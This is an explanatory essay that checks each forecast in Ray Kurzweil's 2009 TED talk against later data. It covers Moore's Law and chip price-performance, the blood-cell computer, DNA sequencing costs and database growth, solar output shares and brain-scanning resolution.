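# Ray Kurzweil's 2009 TED talk: its forecasts and Singularity University

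## What Kurzweil said at TED in February 2009

In *A university for the coming singularity* (2009), a talk of just over eight minutes, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that information technology grows exponentially, made several forecasts on that basis, and announced a new school called Singularity University. He gave the talk on 3 February 2009 in Long Beach, California, at the annual TED (Technology, Entertainment, Design) conference. The Los Angeles Times, in *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009), described TED as an invitation-only event that drew people such as Bill Gates, Jane Goodall and Bono.

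Kurzweil was already well known as an inventor. He had led the development of the first machine that read print aloud to blind people and of an electronic keyboard that convincingly imitated a grand piano, and he entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2002, according to Dartmouth's *‘True Genius’ Ray Kurzweil Discusses the Future of Higher Education* (2012). He had also written three books about the future of technology, most recently *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Scientific American's *Singularity University* reports that Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private space flight, got the idea for the university from reading that book. The launch announcement, published by SpaceRef as *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), named both men as presenters at TED, but only Kurzweil speaks in the published recording, and he mentions that Diamandis is in the audience.

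### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows linearly when each period adds the same amount, and exponentially when each period multiplies it by the same factor. Kurzweil illustrated the difference with 30 steps. Counting one, two, three, four gets to 30 by the thirtieth step, while doubling each time (two, four, eight, 16) gets to 1,073,741,824, or as he put it, "a billion".

The most convenient way to describe an exponential trend is by its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over a time t. For a falling cost, the equivalent is the halving time.

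Kurzweil thinks people are bad at this kind of forecasting because their intuition is linear. Someone watching an animal cross the savanna could predict its position well enough by assuming a constant speed. Kurzweil's earlier essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) also gives a mathematical reason. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks much like a straight line, so recent experience suggests a steady pace even when the pace is rising.

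Kurzweil gave the example of a computer he shared as a student at MIT, which filled a building. He said the computer in a 2009 mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, which amounts to a billion times more computing per dollar. He predicted that "we're going to do it again in the next 25 years."

That last claim, a billion-fold gain in 25 years, requires about 30 doublings, or one every ten months. Doubling once a year would give a factor of only about 34 million. Kurzweil believed the doubling time was shrinking. In the 2001 essay he put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time of writing. Five months after the TED talk, in an interview for the Computer History Museum (Spicer's *Ray Kurzweil Interview*, 2009), he said that computing power at a given cost was doubling in less than a year.

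### From vacuum tubes to the recession

Progress in computing is best known through Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil prefers to measure price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. In the 2001 essay, he argued that price-performance doubles every year because every two years chips hold twice as many transistors and the smaller transistors run about twice as fast, which together make a fourfold gain.

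Kurzweil told the TED audience that Moore's Law would end around 2020 but that computing would keep growing, because information technology advances "through a series of S-curves". An S-curve starts slowly, climbs steeply and then flattens as a method nears its limits. Kurzweil calls each such method a paradigm. In the 1950s engineers made vacuum tubes smaller every year until they could not shrink them further without losing the vacuum. Computers still went on improving, first with transistors and then with integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits that assemble themselves to come next.

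Kurzweil argues that information technologies keep growing exponentially across successive paradigms. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, though he did not use the phrase at TED. In 2001 he attributed the growth to two feedback loops: engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, and people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

Kurzweil's main exhibit was a chart of 49 well-known computers, beginning with the equipment that processed the 1890 US census. Its vertical scale was logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appeared as a straight line. He said the gain over the whole period was measurable in trillions, but he was more impressed by how smooth the line was. It had continued through wars, booms and slumps, and the Great Depression "made not a dent" in it.

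This mattered to his audience because the United States was in the middle of its worst recession since the 1930s. Kurzweil predicted that the growth of information technology would continue "unabated". He meant growth in what technology can do per dollar, so a bad year for chip companies' sales would not have refuted him. He had updated his charts only through 2007, and the recession began that December, so they could not show whether the recession had slowed that growth. His prediction rested instead on the precedent of the Depression.

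He also said that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and half a billion in 2009, which works out to a doubling about every 17 months. The cost of a transistor cycle, which also takes the transistor's speed into account, was by his figures falling by half each year. Kurzweil said that even as prices fell, spending on information technology had grown by 18 percent a year, after inflation, for half a century. If prices halved each year while spending grew at that rate, buyers must have bought about 2.4 times as much information technology each year as the year before.

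### Beyond computers

Kurzweil then widened the claim to any technology "where we can measure the underlying information properties". His first example was DNA sequencing, which means reading DNA out letter by letter. The amount of DNA data sequenced had doubled every year, and the cost had halved every year. He recalled that halfway through the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of a person's DNA, sceptics complained that it had finished only 1 percent of the work. He considered it on schedule, since seven more doublings turn 1 percent into 128 percent. The anecdote illustrates his point about linear intuition, though his reasoning only works if the doublings continue.

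Kurzweil cited brain scanning to answer critics who say that faster hardware is no use without better software. He said the spatial resolution of brain scans (how small a detail they can show) was doubling every year, as was the amount of data about the brain. Researchers had already turned such data into working models of about 20 brain regions, and he expected that work to supply the missing software.

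His last example was energy. He said that solar energy production had been doubling every two years and was "only eight doublings away" from meeting all human energy needs. He counted solar power as an information technology because manufacturers were starting to apply nanotechnology, engineering at the molecular scale, to solar panels.

### Does a past curve guarantee a successor?

The main objection is that past growth does not ensure that a new technology will be ready when the old one reaches its limits. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential curve, so early data cannot show where the curve will flatten or whether another technology will take over afterwards. A post on Econlib (2008), an economics website, raised this objection to Kurzweil's solar forecast. It argued that the doubling would stop if nobody found an efficient solar technology that worked at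 large scale, and that growth should speed up if somebody did. Either way, the post argued, two decades of doubling every two years would be lucky.

Kurzweil replies that Moore's Law was the fifth paradigm in computing, not the first. Before integrated circuits came electromechanical calculators, machines built from relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes and single transistors, and each time one approach reached its limit, another replaced it. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he attributed this pattern to the pressure that a stalling paradigm puts on researchers to find the next one. His candidate for the next paradigm was three-dimensional circuits. He told Spicer that Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, had them working in experimental form and expected them to take over before flat chips reached their limit.

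This argument is reasonable for computing but not conclusive. Five paradigms give only four transitions, which is a small sample, and research pressure can increase effort without ensuring that there is another paradigm to find. The argument is weaker for the other technologies, because at TED Kurzweil showed a succession of paradigms only for computers. For DNA and solar power, he showed a smooth curve and assumed a similar succession.

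Solar power is the most doubtful member of the group. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that his law covers only information technologies. Razors, he noted, went from one blade to two to four, but nobody should extrapolate from that. He argued that information technologies can keep improving past the limits of any one paradigm because handling a bit of information takes almost no resources. A solar panel, however well engineered, still has to cover enough ground to catch the energy it delivers. Kurzweil told the TED audience that the Earth receives 10,000 times more sunlight than people need, which shows that sunlight will not run out, but not that people will build panels at an exponential rate.

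Kurzweil also appealed to his own record, saying that he had been making predictions for about 30 years. He counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and scored 102 of them as entirely or "essentially" correct. He later revised the count to 127 out of 147. Critics disputed the scoring. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie called most of the predictions so full of loopholes that they were almost unfalsifiable. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had nine volunteers judge 172 statements from the book, and 42 percent of their judgments were "true" or "weakly true" while 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false".

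### The forecasts and their dates

Kurzweil named only one calendar year in his forecasts, 2020. The other due dates below come from counting forward from 2009.

| Forecast | How the date follows | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law ends | Kurzweil gave the year | About 2020 |
| Solar power meets all energy needs | Eight doublings of two years each | 2025 |
| Computing per dollar rises a billion-fold | "In the next 25 years" | 2034 |
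| A computer that fits in a pocket in 2009 fits in a blood cell | "In 25 years" | 2034 |
| The amount of DNA data doubles every year | Continuing trend | No date |
| The cost of sequencing DNA halves every year | Continuing trend | No date |
| The spatial resolution of brain scans doubles every year | Continuing trend | No date |

Kurzweil worded the three undated trends as descriptions of the past. It is still fair to treat them as forecasts, because he wrote in 2010 that his graphs "are themselves predictions" and that he meant them to imply the trends would continue.

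Kurzweil told Spicer that Moore's Law would reach a physical limit by around 2020. The key features on a chip would then measure about four nanometres (billionths of a metre), roughly the width of 20 carbon atoms, and engineers would be unable to shrink them further. His forecast about blood cells also rests on a trend in size. He said in the same interview that computers were shrinking a hundredfold in volume per decade, which comes to a factor of 100,000 over 25 years.

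The solar forecast is less precise than it appears. Eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256, so solar power must have been supplying about 0.4 percent of the total when he spoke. He did not say whether that total was electricity alone or primary energy, which is all the energy a society uses, including fuel for heating and transport. When Feeney (2011) interviewed him for the magazine *Grist* two years later, he spoke of half a percent of the world's energy and again counted eight doublings, or 16 years, but added a couple more because demand would grow in the meantime. The 2025 date does not allow for that growth, and two more doublings would move it to around 2029.

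Kurzweil left two of his best-known dates out of the talk. He has long predicted that computers will match human intelligence by 2029, and he repeated that date to Spicer in July 2009, correcting the interviewer, who had said 2039. In *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted the singularity for 2045. By this he means the time when people merge with machine intelligence and change becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. At TED he said the word "singularity" only in the names of his book and the new university. He came closest to the idea when he said that "we ultimately will merge with this technology", without giving a date.

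## Computing: Moore's Law, a billion-fold gain and a computer the size of a blood cell

The earliest date in the talk is around 2020, when Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end. Whether it did depends on what the term means. People use it for growth in the number of transistors on a chip, the falling cost of each transistor, and the shrinking of transistor features. These trends went together for decades because smaller features let factories fit more transistors onto the same piece of silicon for about the same money, but they no longer do.

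### Has Moore's Law ended?

The number of transistors on a chip is still rising, though since about 2010 the count has taken slightly more than two years to double. Nvidia's 2026 AI processor, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors. Nvidia builds it from two pieces of silicon joined in one package, each about as large as chip-making machines can print, so part of the growth comes from using more silicon rather than packing transistors more densely.

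Cost per transistor has improved much less. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google showed an industry conference that this cost had been flat or rising since 2012, when the chipmaker TSMC began mass production of its 28-nanometre process. Analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated that the later 3-nanometre process reduced cost per transistor by about 15 percent, the smallest saving for any major process in over 50 years.

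Transistors appear to cost more to make on the newest processes. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) modelled the cost of a large AI chip and estimated that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's N5 process and about $11 on A16, three generations later. Bajarin is more confident in the upward trend than in the exact figures. One cause is that a factory with the same output now costs nearly twice as much.

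Kurzweil said in the talk that a dollar bought half a billion transistors in 2009. At his rate of doubling, it would buy about two trillion by 2026, but at Bajarin's A16 cost it buys about 90 million. The comparison is not quite fair, because Kurzweil was probably counting memory chips, which are cheaper per transistor than processors. But memory prices have also fallen much more slowly since 2010 than before, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*.

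Kurzweil expected chip features to stop shrinking at about four nanometres. TSMC and Samsung began volume production of "5-nanometre" chips in 2020, but such names are marketing labels and don't show that his forecast was accurate. The names stopped matching the size of any part of the transistor around 2011, and the real features are larger. Engineers are still shrinking the features, but gaining less from it. SemiAnalysis expected most designs to become about 30 percent denser on the 3-nanometre process, well short of the advertised 56 percent.

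Kurzweil was roughly right about the end of Moore's Law if the law means that each generation makes transistors cheaper, although that stopped or nearly stopped several years before 2020. He was wrong if it means that chips keep gaining transistors, because they still do and have not reached the physical limit he described to Spicer.

### What came next

The three-dimensional, self-assembling molecular circuits that Kurzweil expected next have not replaced silicon chips. On steve.blog (2024), the investor Steve Jurvetson extended Kurzweil's price-performance chart to 128 years and marked which kind of chip held the record. The lead passed from Intel's general-purpose processors to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, and then towards chips designed only for AI, all of them made of silicon.

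The three-dimensional part of the forecast did better. Samsung began selling flash memory with vertically stacked cells in 2013, and Rubin uses memory chips stacked 12 high. Stacking processors is harder because of heat. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that extra layers do not make each transistor more efficient, so most of the transistors in a tall stack would have to stay off most of the time.

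Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down where the gains came from. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) compares the K20X, a GPU from 2012, with the B200 from 2024. Over that period, the number of operations per second that one processor could perform when running an AI model grew about 5,000-fold. The factors below multiply to roughly that total.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
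|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that each do more work | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing, including smaller transistors | 3 |
| Skipping some of the calculations (sparsity) | 2 |
| More silicon per processor | 2 |

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a number written with fewer bits is less precise but takes less circuitry and energy to process. AI models tolerate this imprecision well. The gain from instructions comes from reducing overhead. A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, and for a single multiplication and addition this takes about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. When one instruction triggers a whole block of matrix arithmetic, the overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic.

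Smaller transistors, which drive Moore's Law, contributed very little. The breakdown covers only arithmetic, so it leaves out chip stacking, which is used for memory. The stacked memory delivers data fast enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, a benefit that peak speed does not measure.

This partly supports Kurzweil. He named the wrong successor, but engineers did find other ways to improve computers when shrinking transistors became less useful. Some of these gains can happen only once, which is less encouraging for his thesis. Designers have already gone from 32 bits to four, so they can halve the length of a number at most twice more. Dally expected better number formats, sparsity and data movement to yield perhaps another tenfold gain in energy efficiency, which is a little over three doublings.

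### A billion-fold gain by 2034

The billion-fold forecast requires price-performance to double every ten months, or grow about 129 percent a year. At that rate, it would be about 2.5 million times its level at the time of the talk by late 2026. Kurzweil cited a yearly halving of costs, but even that would be too slow to meet the forecast.

The best recent data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, it would grow about 21,000-fold in 25 years. Even the top of Epoch's range, 66 percent a year, would give a gain of only about 320,000-fold, far below the billion-fold forecast.

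Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But a longer comparison gives nearly the same result. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivered about 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar. At Kurzweil's pace, the gain over the same nine years would have been about 1,700-fold.

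High profits explain only a small part of the shortfall. Nvidia charges a large margin, and Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch prices at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase. If competition brought every chip to the same performance per dollar, the one-time gain would be less than one and a half doublings.

### How the choice of number format changes the result

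These figures depend on what counts as a calculation. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long leaves a chip's measured performance unchanged. Dally counts every operation equally. On his figures, the P100 performed 21.2 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and the B200 performs 20,000 trillion on four-bit numbers, a gain of about 940-fold. Weighting the operations by the length of the numbers, as Epoch AI does, cuts the gain to about 240-fold.

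The same adjustment in reverse would raise Epoch's 37-fold gain per dollar to about 150-fold. Starting from the P100's 32-bit speed would double that to about 300-fold, still less than a fifth of the gain Kurzweil's forecast required.

A stricter method holds the number format fixed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic throughout and notes that this may understate the performance of modern chips, since AI developers usually train models at lower precision. That caveat is fair for measuring how much AI a dollar buys, but Kurzweil's claim was about computing in general, and four-bit arithmetic is useless for most of what people did with a computer in 2009. Epoch's method seems a reasonable compromise.

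### Kurzweil's own figures

Kurzweil's more recent numbers are much more favourable than Epoch's but still fall short of the talk's forecast. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance was doubling about every 16 months. His chart plots the best price-performance that any machine had achieved, not the average purchase, so this is close to a best case. Doubling every 16 months for 25 years gives a gain of about 440,000-fold, and the billion-fold gain forecast in the talk is more than 2,000 times larger.

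| Basis | Doubling time | Gain by late 2026 | Gain over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The TED forecast | 10 months | 2.5 million | 1 billion |
| Costs halving every year | 12 months | 220,000 | 34 million |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 16 months | 10,000 | 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 years | 1,200 | 21,000 |

The gains in the lower rows are extrapolations, with each rate applied to the whole period since the talk.

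Kurzweil (2024) gave an even better figure when he returned to TED that year. In *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, he put a Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar and a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion. Including the Nvidia chip in the gain since 2005 shortens the doubling time to about 15 months, which yields just over a million-fold gain in 25 years. It also brings back the problem of number formats, because the B200, at a price of $40,000, would reach half a trillion only with four-bit arithmetic.

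### Is growth speeding up?

The forecast could still come true if the doubling time were shrinking, as Kurzweil believed. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a LessWrong post that extends his chart to 2023, argues that it is. According to the post, studies of recent years capture only one paradigm as it flattens, while the curve since 1900 has bent steadily upwards. On the post's fit, the doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years and falling, and price-performance might rise about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

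If price-performance had doubled every 0.93 years, as the post predicted, it would have grown nearly eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI measured a rise of about 2.5-fold. The two measures differ somewhat, because Epoch averages over everything people bought while the post uses the best value available. Still, the gap is wide, and nothing in Epoch's data suggests the predicted pace.

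A former chip designer made a better objection in the comments on the post, using a list of the cheapest computing available in different years. A 100-fold gain took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and 11 years from 2012. By this measure growth was slowing, with doubling times of about 11, 16 and then 20 months. The ten-month doubling time in Kurzweil's forecast is closer to the pace of the boom years around 2000 than to any pace since.

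The cause of the slowdown is well understood. Kurzweil's case for yearly doubling depended on transistors getting faster as well as more numerous. The speed gains relied on Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. As transistors shrank, each one's power use fell in proportion to its area, so engineers could raise the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) without overheating the chip.

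Around 2004, smaller transistors stopped using proportionately less power, and clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second. Kurzweil still gave the figure as "several billion" in 2024. Without the gain in speed, his reasoning implies a doubling every two years, close to what researchers have measured. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found doubling times of 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

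Clock speeds had been flat for about five years when Kurzweil spoke at TED, so one of the two factors behind growth in computing had gone. It is hard to see why he still expected that growth to accelerate. He may have thought that parallel processing, in which many circuits work at once, would make up the difference. It partly did, and the rise of GPUs is the best evidence.

### Did the recession make a dent?

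Kurzweil predicted that the growth of information technology would continue "unabated" through the recession of 2008–09. Growth did continue, as his figure of 11,200-fold since 2005 shows, but its pace dropped between the late 1990s and the 2010s. Heat explains the slowdown much better than the economy does, because the trouble with clock speeds began several years before the recession and the slower pace lasted long after it.

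A small slowdown during the recession is harder to rule out. Charts like Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's plot record-setting machines over a century or so on a logarithmic scale, so a six-month delay in one generation of chips would not be visible. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the recession did no lasting damage to the trend.

### A computer in a blood cell

Kurzweil also forecast that a computer that fit in a pocket in 2009 would shrink to fit inside a blood cell by 2034. A phone from 2009 had a volume of about 90 cubic centimetres, while a human red blood cell has a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). The phone is therefore about a trillion times larger by volume, so it would have to shrink about 10,000-fold in each dimension.

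Kurzweil's own account of the past does not support his forecast that computers would shrink a trillion-fold in 25 years. In the talk, he said that the computer in a phone was a million times smaller than the one he had used as a student some 40 years earlier. At the rate he gave Spicer, computers would shrink only 100,000-fold by 2034 and would not shrink a trillion-fold until about 2069.

Perhaps he meant only the chip, without the screen, battery and case. A bare chip one centimetre square and a tenth of a millimetre thick has about 100 million times the volume of a red blood cell. Shrinking the chip to that size would be far easier than shrinking the whole device, but it would still take a reduction about 1,000 times greater than his rate would produce.

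The density of current chips provides another check. If each half of Nvidia's Rubin is about 860 square millimetres, close to the largest area that chip-making machines can print at once, it holds roughly 200 transistors per square micrometre. Around 10,000 would fit on a red cell, which is a disc about eight micrometres across. The working memory alone of a 2009 smartphone stored on the order of a billion bits, each using at least one transistor. Fitting those transistors into a red cell at Rubin's density would take about 100,000 layers. Since the cell is about two micrometres thick, each layer would have to be thinner than an atom.

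In December 2025, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan announced programmable swimming robots that measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, each with an onboard computer. One of these robots has the volume of about 33,000 red blood cells, and its computer is far weaker than the one in a 2009 phone. Kurzweil's forecast runs to 2034, but meeting it would require something like the molecular circuits he had in mind, with parts far smaller than any transistor in production.

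## DNA sequencing, solar power and artificial intelligence

DNA sequencing offers the clearest test of the talk's claims outside computing. Kurzweil claimed that its cost halved and the amount of data doubled each year, and that progress had been smooth since the Human Genome Project began in 1990.

### The cost of sequencing a genome

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which helped lead the American part of the project, has collected cost reports from its sequencing centres since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* gives the cost of sequencing a human genome as $232,735 in January 2009, the month before the talk, and $562 in May 2022, when its data series ends. The cost fell 414-fold in a little over 13 years, halving every 18 months on average. If it had halved every year, it would have fallen to about $23.

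The pace varied enormously along the way.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2009 | $7.1 million | $232,735 | 3 months |
| January 2009 to January 2012 | $232,735 | $7,666 | 7 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 | $562 | 33 months |

The sudden drop in sequencing costs came from new machines. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures switch to second-generation sequencers in January 2008. The older machines read each fragment of DNA in its own thin glass tube, while the new ones read millions of short fragments at once. This was a new paradigm in Kurzweil's sense, and a better example than any he gave outside computing.

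But the cost did not fall smoothly. Sequencing on the older machines had been getting cheaper at the slower pace for about a decade. *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues, 1998) put the cost at about 50 cents per base (one letter of DNA) in October 1998. By November 2002 it was under nine cents, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*, which is also a halving every 20 months. Between 2001 and the talk, the cost halved every ten months on average, but only because it fell sharply in the last 15 months.

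Part of that fall in cost reflects an easier task, because for its figures from 2008 onward the NHGRI assumes that a laboratory is sequencing a human genome and can use an existing one as a guide. All the figures exclude the cost of quality control and most of the data analysis.

For more than five years after the talk, sequencing costs were lower than yearly halving would have made them. The decline then fell behind that pace because the second-generation machines improved much more slowly after 2012. Prices are still falling. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, advertised a $60 genome. That price again implies a halving every 18 months since January 2009, whereas yearly halving would have brought it to about one dollar. Customers pay more than the machine-maker's figure. In August 2026, for example, Human Longevity (2026) began selling a clinical-grade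 genome for $599.

### The amount of DNA data

Even before the talk, public DNA databases were taking more than a year to double. A 2008 article, *Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, gave a doubling time of 16.4 months for the main European database.

Growth has since slowed. GenBank, the American database, exchanges records with its European and Japanese counterparts. Together they held about 450 billion bases of assembled sequence in September 2012, according to *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*. The records in NCBI's *GenBank Release 274.0* (October 2026) add up to 65.4 trillion bases, a 145-fold increase in 14 years, or one doubling about every two years. At Kurzweil's rate, the increase would have been about 17,000-fold.

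GenBank is an imperfect measure because it stores sequences that researchers have already pieced together, and sequencing the same species again adds little to it. Archives of raw data come closer to what Kurzweil described, but their growth has slowed even more. They were doubling every 20.6 months in October 2015. By January 2025, the European archive held 108 quadrillion bases and was doubling about every 45 months, according to *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories*.

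Hospitals and companies keep a lot of human DNA data private, so total sequencing may have grown faster than the public archives. Kurzweil's claim also did well for a time on a narrower measure, the number of available human genomes. *Essential nucleic acid omics*, a 2026 review, reports that this number doubled every seven months from 2001 to 2015.

### Was the genome project 1 percent done at half time?

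Kurzweil's story about the Human Genome Project depends on what counts as halfway. The original plan ran for 15 years from 1990, and the U.S. Department of Energy marked the halfway point in 1998 with *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint*. That October, Collins and colleagues reported that about 6 percent of the human sequence was complete. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* cites a figure of 10 percent from Bob Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centres.

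The project finished in April 2003, so its midpoint was in early 1997. Counting back from 6 percent at one doubling a year gives just under 2 percent at that date, so Kurzweil's 1 percent was probably too low, though not wildly so.

Kurzweil was more accurate about the pace. Going from 6 percent to 100 percent takes about four doublings, which the project completed in four and a half years, or one every 13 months. It finished about two years ahead of its original schedule, a better result than he described.

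However, the doublings came from increased funding as well as better technology. The project could sequence about 90 million bases a year in late 1998 and more than 1.4 billion by late 2002, roughly a 16-fold increase. Over the same period, the cost per base fell between fivefold and sixfold. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres rose from $71 million to $199 million, or 2.8-fold. Multiplied together, these two changes account for almost all of the increase. About two and a half of the four doublings in capacity came from cheaper sequencing, and one and a half came from more money.

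Kurzweil could answer that his theory includes rising investment, but that investment came from a decision that could have gone the other way. Collins and colleagues called the new deadline "highly ambitious, even audacious" and said that meeting it would require continued support from the government and Congress. They also noted that two private ventures had just announced plans to sequence much of the genome. Someone who doubted in 1997 that the project would get the money was not necessarily thinking linearly.

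### Solar power: eight doublings from the wrong start

The solar forecast was the talk's most precise claim about energy. Solar output grew almost as fast as Kurzweil predicted, but the forecast failed because he was wrong about the starting level.

Kurzweil's figure of eight doublings to reach 100 percent implies that solar power started from a share of about 0.39 percent. In 2008 the world's solar panels and solar power stations generated about 12 terawatt-hours (TWh; one is a billion kilowatt-hours). That was 0.06 percent of the world's electricity, about 20,000 TWh, and less than 0.01 percent of its primary energy, roughly 140,000 TWh. The implied share was more than six times too high for electricity and about 45 times too high for all energy.

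Solar output reached 2,778 TWh in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). That is about 230 times the 2008 figure of 12 TWh, or 7.85 doublings in 17 years. Eight doublings would bring output to 3,072 TWh, which it should pass in 2026, since it was growing by 30 percent a year. Probably few other energy forecasts from 2009 came as close on growth.

| | Electricity | Primary energy |
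|---|---|---|
| Solar's share in 2008 | 0.06% | 0.009% |
| Share that eight doublings require | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Doublings needed from 2008, with demand unchanged | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| Solar's share in 2025 | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Doublings still needed, with demand unchanged | 3.5 | 5.9 |

The primary energy column slightly understates solar power's contribution. Power stations and engines lose much of their fuel's energy as heat, so one unit of solar electricity can replace more than one unit of fuel. Some statisticians adjust for this, which raises solar's 2025 share to around 4 percent. An economy that ran on electricity would also need less energy in total, but even if it needed only half as much, solar power would need just one fewer doubling to meet the demand.

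The source of Kurzweil's starting share is unclear. He repeated the forecast for years with similar numbers. The first row below comes from a viewer's notes on a television appearance, *Ray Kurzweil predictions*, and covers all renewable energy. The 2010 row comes from notes on a talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank.

| Year | What Kurzweil forecast | Falls due |
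|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A full switch to renewables within 20 years | 2028 |
| 2009 | Eight doublings | 2025 |
| 2010 | Eight doublings | 2026 |
| 2011 | Eight doublings, plus a couple for rising demand | 2027, or about 2031 |
| 2016 | Six doublings | 2028 |

If solar output was doubling every two years, the doublings left should have fallen from eight to seven between 2009 and 2011. Kurzweil still gave eight in 2011, which moved his forecast date back. By 2016 he was putting solar's share at 2 percent. Ember puts solar output in 2015 at 256 TWh, which was about 1 percent of the world's electricity and less than 0.2 percent of its primary energy. Each time, Kurzweil had the growth rate roughly right but overestimated the starting share.

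### From cheaper panels to more panels

Kurzweil's theory is mainly about what a dollar buys, and for computers he plotted price-performance. For solar power, however, he plotted total energy produced. That switch is also a problem, since prices can fall without output rising, and output can rise because governments pay for it.

Electronic Design's *Kurzweil Speculates on Solar Energy, Health and Other Topics* reports a talk in Florida in which Kurzweil argued that information technology was doubling every two years, so our knowledge of solar energy and our ability to use it were eight doublings from meeting all our needs. This argument treats knowledge and deployment as growing together, but deployment also requires building factories and connecting solar farms to the grid.

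The best defence of Kurzweil's argument is that the price of solar panels and the number produced are linked. The price has tended to fall by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. Lower prices then attract more buyers, who pay for more factories. This is much like the feedback he described for computers, but slower, because it takes about three doublings of total production to halve the price.

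Solar growth has slowed as the industry has expanded. Output doubled about every 19 months between 2008 and 2015, faster than Kurzweil predicted, and about every three years between 2015 and 2025. If it kept doubling every three years and demand stayed the same, solar power would match the world's electricity use in the mid-2030s and its primary energy use in the early 2040s.

It is uncertain whether solar power can keep growing at this rate. China accounted for more than half of the growth in 2025, so a change in Chinese policy could alter the trend. Solar panels also produce nothing at night, which matters more as their share of electricity rises. Ember estimates that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14 percent of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. However, battery prices fell 45 percent in 2025, and solar grew faster that year than in any of the previous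 seven. Solar's growth may have begun to flatten, as in an S-curve, but the strong growth in 2025 makes that hard to judge.

### Learning the brain's software

Kurzweil expected the software for AI to come from working models of brain regions. His examples of regions that researchers had already modelled were the auditory cortex, parts of the visual cortex, the cerebellum and slices of the cerebral cortex.

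Kurzweil thought that understanding the brain was manageable because the genome, which guides its growth, is small. According to IEET's notes, he said the brain's design would come to at most half a million lines of code. The brain could still have trillions of connections because the design repeats itself. But a short genome doesn't mean that the brain is easy to understand. The genome guides how cells grow and interact, and the finished brain also depends on the body and on experience.

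Brain scanning has improved more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. An ordinary MRI scan in 2009 showed details about a millimetre across. If resolution had doubled every year, scanners in 2026 would show details of about eight nanometres, enough to see individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) in a living person. In 2024 French researchers published images from Iseult, the most powerful MRI scanner built for people, with details of about 0.2 millimetres. That is a little over two doublings, compared with the 17 his trend required.

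Researchers can see synapses only by slicing up dead tissue and photographing it with electron microscopes. They have made great progress with this method:

- In 2024 an international team called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Other researchers used it to build a computer model that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding.
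- In 2025 a project called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion synapses.
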